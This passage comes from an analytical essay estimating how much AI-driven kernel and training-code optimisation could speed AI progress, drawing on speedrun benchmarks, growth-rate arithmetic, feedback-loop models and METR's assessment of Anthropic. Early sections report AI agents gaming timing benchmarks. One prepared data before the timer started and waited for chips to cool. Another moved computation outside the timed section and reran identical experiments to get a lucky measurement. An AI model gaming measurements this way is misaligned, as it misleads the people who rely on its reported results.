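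Fable 5's work produced a 22% gain according to the automatic score, but people had to read its code and measure it again to separate the genuine improvement from the rest. Fable 5 had prepared data before timing began, looked for unusually fast machines and paused for a minute before each timed run to let the chip cool. None of this would help in a long training run, where preparing data counts towards the running time and the chip has no chance to cool.

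### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

The largest speedup figure for a complete training program comes from a test that Anthropic runs on every new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives averages of 16.5× for Claude Opus 4.5, 34× for Opus 4.6 and 52× for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested by April 2026.

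The baseline is the code that Claude receives, which must have been very inefficient. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. No well-run large training run has room for a fourfold gain at the same number format. A program could gain a factor of 52 from utilisation alone only if it started below 2% of peak. The same system card reports a best speedup of 399× on a single kernel and equates 200× on that task with eight hours of human work, so that starting code was even less efficient.

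The rise from 3× to 52× still shows that the models became much better at finding and removing waste in a small program, but their gains on a program that experts have already tuned may not have grown 17-fold. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its recent models exceeded the human thresholds on these tasks, so the tests could no longer rule out a large effect on AI research. But based on its daily use of Mythos Preview, it judged that the model was not yet dramatically speeding up AI progress.

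The measurements also had to be checked. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the recorded time covered only looking up the answer. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the average. On a separate optimisation job, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished, most of them with identical code, to try to get a better measurement by chance.

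All of these results are for small programs. Anthropic also reports in its essay that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that figure can't be converted into a training speedup, because a company can have AI write most of its code and still train at the same MFU as before.

### What small runs leave out

Across all these cases, the size of the gain depends largely on how well people had tuned the starting code:

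| Case | Starting code | Speedup of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, AlphaEvolve | Tuned by specialists at a leading developer | 1.01× |
| NanoGPT speedrun, Opus 4.8 | Nearly two years of public competition | 1.015× |
| Image-classifier speedrun, Fable 5 | Existing record | 1.08× |
| nanochat, autoresearch | Several weeks of intensive tuning | 1.12× |
| Klarna's model, AlphaEvolve | Unknown | 2× |
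| Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview | A person could make it 4× as fast in a day | 52× |

The NanoGPT speedrun shows the same effect within one project. Before the 19th record, each 1% of improvement cost about $200 in human labour, less than a tenth of what it cost afterwards. Early contestants could copy methods that other researchers had already developed. An automated optimiser that starts from neglected code has the same advantage, but loses most of it on a leading developer's main training run.

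Small runs also avoid most of the losses that come with a large cluster. The NanoGPT speedrun uses eight chips in one machine, and autoresearch searched on a single chip, so an agent there never has to deal with a pipeline bubble, a slow network between machines or one faulty chip among thousands. In the budget for a run at 40% MFU, better kernels could mainly reduce the losses from awkward matrix shapes and from operations limited by memory. Halving both losses would make the run about 15% faster, and removing them would make it about 30% faster. No agent has come close to that on a complete, well-tuned language model.

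Experiments are also far cheaper at a small scale. An 86-second run on eight H100s costs about 40 cents at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, so METR could repeat a measurement 40 times for about $15. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's pretraining once would cost more than $5 million, so an agent that needs hundreds of complete runs to find a 1% gain can't do them on a frontier model.

This difficulty is smaller for changes that affect only the speed of training. An agent could time a new kernel or communication schedule at full scale over a few steps, without finishing the run. One step of DeepSeek-V3's training took 20 seconds on 2,048 chips, or about $23 of computing time, so ten steps would cost about $230. The agent would still need access to the whole cluster while it tests, and a change that affects numerical precision would need a much longer trial.

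Most of the published gains on small runs mix such changes with changes to the training method, and a speedrun's time reflects both. Opus 4.8's largest gain came from a shorter training schedule that gave more time to long texts, while GPT-5.5's faster data loading changed only execution. Autoresearch and Fable 5 mainly improved the method. Forecasters can learn more from these gains about automated algorithm research than about how much unused computing power an agent could recover.

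Methods that work on a small model may fail on a large one. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, so methods that help only small models contribute little. Some discoveries do carry over. A person invented the Muon optimiser for the NanoGPT speedrun, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Autoresearch's changes have so far passed a much easier test, carrying over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. The 24-layer model trains in about 14 chip-hours, and DeepSeek-V3 took about 185,000 times as many.

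## What a recovered gain would do to the pace of progress

A developer that gets more training out of its chips has, in effect, received some of next year's computing power early. The value of a speedup therefore depends on how fast computing power is growing anyway. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by gᵗ in t years. Setting gᵗ equal to the speedup and solving for t gives the lead in months:

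months = 12 × ln(speedup) / ln(g)

Raising MFU from 40% to 60% makes a run 1.5 times as fast. If training compute grows fivefold each year, that speedup is equivalent to about three months of growth (12 × ln 1.5 / ln 5).

### How the lead depends on growth rates

The table gives the lead in months for several speedups and growth rates. The largest speedup that software could plausibly give a run at 40% MFU is between 1.2 and 1.6 times, and the table has a row for each end of that range.

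| Speedup | Compute 3.3× a year | Compute 4× | Compute 5× | Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | Compute 5×, algorithms 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.5× (40% to 60% MFU) | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.6× | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 2× (40% to 80% MFU) | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 4.5× (11% to 50% MFU) | 15.2 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 4.6 |

The bottom two rows are unrealistic for a well-run developer. An H100 reaches only about 80% of its peak even on matrix multiplication alone, and xAI's leaked figure of 11% may not describe a single run.

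Better algorithms shorten the lead from a recovered gain because they would bring the same capabilities sooner anyway. If compute grows 5× a year and better algorithms make each operation 3× as effective each year, the industry's effective compute grows 15× a year. It then takes only 1.8 months to grow by a factor of 1.5.

The growth rates are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates, many of them from Epoch AI. Training compute for notable models has grown 4–5× a year since 2010, and the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3× a year. The estimate for training compute dates from 2024, and data since then are scarce. Anson Ho wrote in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If that growth has slowed to 2×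 a year while algorithms still improve 3× a year, a 1.5× speedup equals 2.7 months of progress.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more. Ho's best guess is that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, with compute growing 5× a year, a 1.5-times speedup is worth between 0.9 and 2.1 months of progress.

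The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allows a rough check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, multiplying training compute by 2.7 goes with a rise of about 6.5 points, so 1.5 times as much compute should add about 2.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8, which METR had tested by July 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's models therefore gained about a point a month, and at that pace 2.6 points is a lead of less than three months. If the newer models behind the 6.5 figure also had better algorithms, compute alone adds fewer points and the lead is shorter.

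By the same formula, the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training time is worth about two days with compute growing 5× a year.

### Whether forecasts count utilisation twice

A forecaster who adds a utilisation gain to these trends has to check that they don't already include it. If researchers measure training compute in operations performed, higher utilisation counts as extra compute, because the chips perform more operations in the same time. A better algorithm counts as a software gain, because the model needs fewer operations to learn the same thing.

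Several estimates separate algorithmic progress from chip utilisation. The estimate of 3× a year comes from a 2024 study, co-written by Ho, that used models' parameter counts and amounts of training text, neither of which depends on how busy the chips were. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of different designs and compared them at equal numbers of operations, so their results would be the same at 20% utilisation as at 40%. They found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

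Other estimates combine utilisation gains with algorithmic gains. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that three improvements to a small model together had the same effect as using 3.5 times as much compute. One of the three, the FlashAttention kernel, is a utilisation gain because it saves time without making the model learn more from each operation. Multiplying the 3.5 by a rise in MFU from the same kernel would count that rise twice.

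Cunningham and colleagues also risk counting faster execution as algorithmic progress. In a footnote, they illustrate algorithmic progress with the training time needed to match GPT-2, which they say fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 2.55× a year. But training time also falls when kernels get faster. If execution accounted for a factor of 2.5 over the whole period, which is Byrnes's guess for a similar comparison, algorithms improved 2.24× a year.

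Dario Amodei's description of progress inside companies is harder to classify. Josephson quotes him as saying that every leading company regularly finds "compute-equivalent multipliers", mostly small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. The small ones could easily include fused kernels, which is why Byrnes suspects double counting in Amodei's estimates.

The error is small over a period of years, because a factor of 2.5 spread over seven years is only 1.14× a year. It matters more for extrapolation, because any part of a past trend that came from rising utilisation will stop when utilisation reaches its ceiling.

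Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest efficiency gains grow with scale, which also affects the conversion into months. Most of the efficiency gained since the LSTM came from two such changes: the transformer itself, and a better balance between model size and data. If algorithmic progress is largely a by-product of bigger runs, a developer that gets 1.5 times the compute also gets some of the efficiency that comes with scale. In the extreme case where all of it depends on scale, the lead is three months instead of two, the same as with compute alone. But their experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and they extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond that to produce their estimates for large models.

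### Why the gain comes once

Suppose every developer raises its MFU from 40% to 60% next January and growth otherwise continues at 5× a year. A model that would have been possible in January 2029 becomes possible three months earlier, in October 2028. The gain is also three months for a model that would have been possible in January 2035, because the yearly growth factor after the improvement is still 5.

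A gradual improvement looks more like faster growth while it lasts. If developers took three years to raise utilisation from 40% to 60%, training compute would grow about 5.7× a year during that time and 5× a year afterwards. A forecaster who saw only those three years might conclude that progress had permanently accelerated.

The size of the lead also depends on how fast effective compute grows afterwards. If power shortages or a lack of money slowed that growth to 2× a year, a 1.5× speedup would give a lead of seven months.

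### Ways in which an automated optimiser could do more

Larger clusters tend to run less efficiently. In Singh and colleagues' supercomputer tests, four times as many AMD dies did only 2.4 times the work. If developers quadrupled their clusters every year and lost the same share of efficiency each time, their training compute would grow 2.4× a year instead of 4×.

An optimiser that prevented this loss would raise the growth rate for as long as clusters kept growing. But engineers already seem to be preventing most of it, since utilisation has stayed about level for comparable, well-tuned models. Automating their work would save labour but speed up progress only a little, unless the problems of very large clusters were about to become too hard for people to manage.

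The gain is clearer with new chips. Suppose utilisation on each new generation starts at 20% and rises steadily to 40% over 12 months as engineers adapt the software, and an automated optimiser can reach 40% in two months. After two months, a developer with the optimiser would be at 40% and one without it at 23%. The first would train 1.7 times as fast, a lead of about four months. That lead would then shrink and disappear by the end of the year.

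Over that first year, the slower developer averages 30% MFU and the faster one 38%, so the faster one gets 28% more training done. If developers use each chip generation for two years, the advantage over the whole period is 12%. If a new generation arrives every year, the advantage stays at 28%, worth just under two months. The faster developer gains this advantage again with each generation, but the gains don't compound, so the growth rate is unchanged. These numbers are invented, but Lambda had this problem with its B200s, which ran at half the MFU they could reach until engineers replaced settings written for the A100.

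Some chips have low utilisation because their software is poor, as Hu and colleagues found with AMD's. Suppose that a fifth of a developer's peak capacity is in such chips, which run at 10% MFU while the rest run at 40%. Bringing them up to 40% would add 18% to the developer's total throughput, worth a little over a month. The effect could be larger if good software let developers buy from a supplier they had avoided, since chip supply limits how fast they can grow. But this would add to the supply only once, and growth would then depend on how fast factories expand.

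A fourth possible effect is on the choice of model design. A new design starts without fast kernels, so it can look worse than it is. Suppose it needs 30% less arithmetic than the usual design to reach the same loss, but runs at 20% MFU while the usual one runs at 40%. Training then takes 1.4 times as long, and a team in a hurry may drop it. With equally good kernels, the new design would take 30% less time than the usual one.

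An AI system that could write good kernels for any design within a day would let researchers compare designs fairly. The resulting gains would be algorithmic, so the ceiling on utilisation wouldn't limit them. However, careful researchers can already compare designs by loss per operation, which doesn't depend on kernels. They need fast kernels mainly for larger tests, which matter most. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. Nobody seems to have measured how many good designs slow kernels have held back.

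Experiments are probably the most important case, because they use most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies. Experimental code is also likely to be more wasteful than the code for a final run. The research jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined at NVIDIA averaged about a quarter of peak.

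Faster experiments speed up research only to the extent that researchers are short of compute. If compute and labour matter equally, as Davidson and Houlden assume, running 1.5 times as many experiments multiplies total research effort by the square root of 1.5, an increase of 22%. If algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, algorithms improve faster for a while, until further improvements become harder to find, and end up about 22% more efficient than they would have been. Together with the direct speedup of the final run, that gives 1.8 times the effective compute. With compute growing 5× and algorithmic efficiency 3× a year, the lead grows from 1.8 to 2.7 months.

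The equal weights in this calculation are a guess. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. If the two can't easily replace each other and compute is scarcer, extra experiments are worth more than the calculation suggests.

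### Cheaper training and spending on compute

A speedup of 1.5 times also cuts the cost of a given amount of training by a third. Developers might respond by buying fewer chips, which would cancel some of the gain, or by buying more. When DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models prompted predictions that demand for GPUs would fall, Epoch AI argued in another newsletter essay that efficiency gains raise spending on compute.

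The essay gives two reasons. Better efficiency makes large training runs more attractive, because the same money buys a more capable model. It also makes AI services cheaper, and total spending on AI rises if customers can use them in place of other things they pay for, especially human labour. If the price falls by a third, spending rises by half when customers buy 2.25 times as much, but falls by 18% when they buy only 1.22 times as much.

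Epoch AI's evidence is that investment in AI chips rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms rapidly became more efficient. That rules out a strong tendency for efficiency to reduce spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise, since investors had other reasons to invest in AI. The essay avoids relying on the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. It says that efficiency usually reduces consumption in modern energy markets.

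It also describes when the argument would fail. Spending on computers in the United States rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy once most people had the devices they wanted. AI spending could follow the same path if models stopped gaining valuable abilities, because a developer that could run its chatbot on half the chips would then buy fewer chips.

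For now, companies seem to put their efficiency savings into more training. Amodei, quoted by Josephson, says that efficiency gains go entirely into training smarter models and that only a company's finances limit this. A developer that raised its utilisation would probably keep all its chips and might order more. But the saving happens once, so any extra orders would also be a one-off increase. Growth would stay faster only if better models kept bringing in enough revenue to pay for still more compute.

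### The feedback argument

A stronger reason to think that a small gain could matter a great deal is that it could compound. Better models write better optimisers, which let developers train still better models. AlphaEvolve completed one round of this loop when it sped up the training of Gemini. Anthropic describes a broader version, in which a company hands over more and more of AI development to AI systems until one can design its own successor, but says this has not happened yet.

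Feedback alone is not enough for runaway progress, because each round could add less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. They break the loop into three links:

1. More research effort improves algorithms. They assume that both have tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually brings a 1% improvement.
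2. Better algorithms make models more capable. A 1% improvement adds 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. More capable models add to research effort. The size of this effect is the least certain.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if a 1% gain leads, after one pass round the loop, to a further gain of more than 1%. With these numbers, that requires each additional index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that Claude gained after February 2025, that is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think even the survey answers were very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

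That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 3× a year for algorithmic progress. If the figure is Ho's 10× and research effort still triples, a 1% increase in effort would bring a 2.1% improvement, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may now be growing much faster than 3× a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Ho also thinks that models like the one used here overstate the return to research, because they count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. He considers an explosion of software progress less likely than he did before studying the question. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

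Even below the threshold, feedback makes a one-time gain larger. At 9% per point, each 1% of extra effective compute leads to about 0.6% more through better research, then another 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. A speedup of 1.5 times would then grow to about 2.6 times, raising the lead from 1.8 months to a little over four. This growth would take time, because researchers have to turn the extra effort into better algorithms. The estimate also relies on the same survey.

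### Why a ceiling stops the kernel part of the loop

Only something that can keep improving can sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues use kernels as their example of limited room for improvement, because a kernel at 50% efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most. Suppose a run starts at 40% MFU, software can raise it to at most 64%, and each new model's optimiser closes half of the remaining gap to that limit.

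| Model generation | MFU | Speedup over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | – |
| First | 52% | 1.30× |
| Second | 58% | 1.12× |
| Third | 61% | 1.05× |
| Fourth | 62.5% | 1.02× |

The optimisers could get much better from one generation to the next without changing the outcome, because a perfect one would reach 64% immediately and leave nothing for its successor to recover.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way for such progress to stall. If training consists of two necessary processes whose costs add up, and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for most of the total cost. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the first process and then slows again. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, so it should help much more with kernels than with new architectures.

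METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which the agents' progress slowed sharply, suggest the same thing. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that running more AI researchers currently adds little on optimisation tasks, though the agents started from code with few easy improvements left.

A sustained feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own development, would therefore have to rely mainly on better algorithms and data. Kernel optimisers could contribute by letting experiments and AI systems that do research run on less computing time, but that contribution is also limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

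### Recent evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic publishes more than its rivals about whether AI is speeding up its research, and its estimates rose quickly during 2026. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

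METR published the most detailed outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November 2026. After spending about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the speedup since October 2025 was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

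*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI, mostly to AI that assists human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

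Better utilisation can explain only a small part of a change this large. Doubling the pace for a year produces an extra 12 months of progress. For a well-run developer, the largest plausible speedup from software is 1.6 times, which would add between two and three and a half months of progress, and only once. If METR measured training compute in operations performed, a jump in utilisation would also have appeared in its data as faster growth in compute, and METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause.

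A doubled pace of progress would not show whether AI self-improvement had become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its model, rapid progress need not be self-sustaining, and progress can become self-sustaining before anyone sees it speed up.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that doubling would push Cunningham and colleagues' calculation over the threshold of 15% per point if the newer model is less than about 4.5 points better. But METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence,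 and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR saw no convincing sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although its view changed several times during the study. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers a road map. The public therefore doesn't know how much of the speedup came from faster kernels and how much from better algorithms or data.
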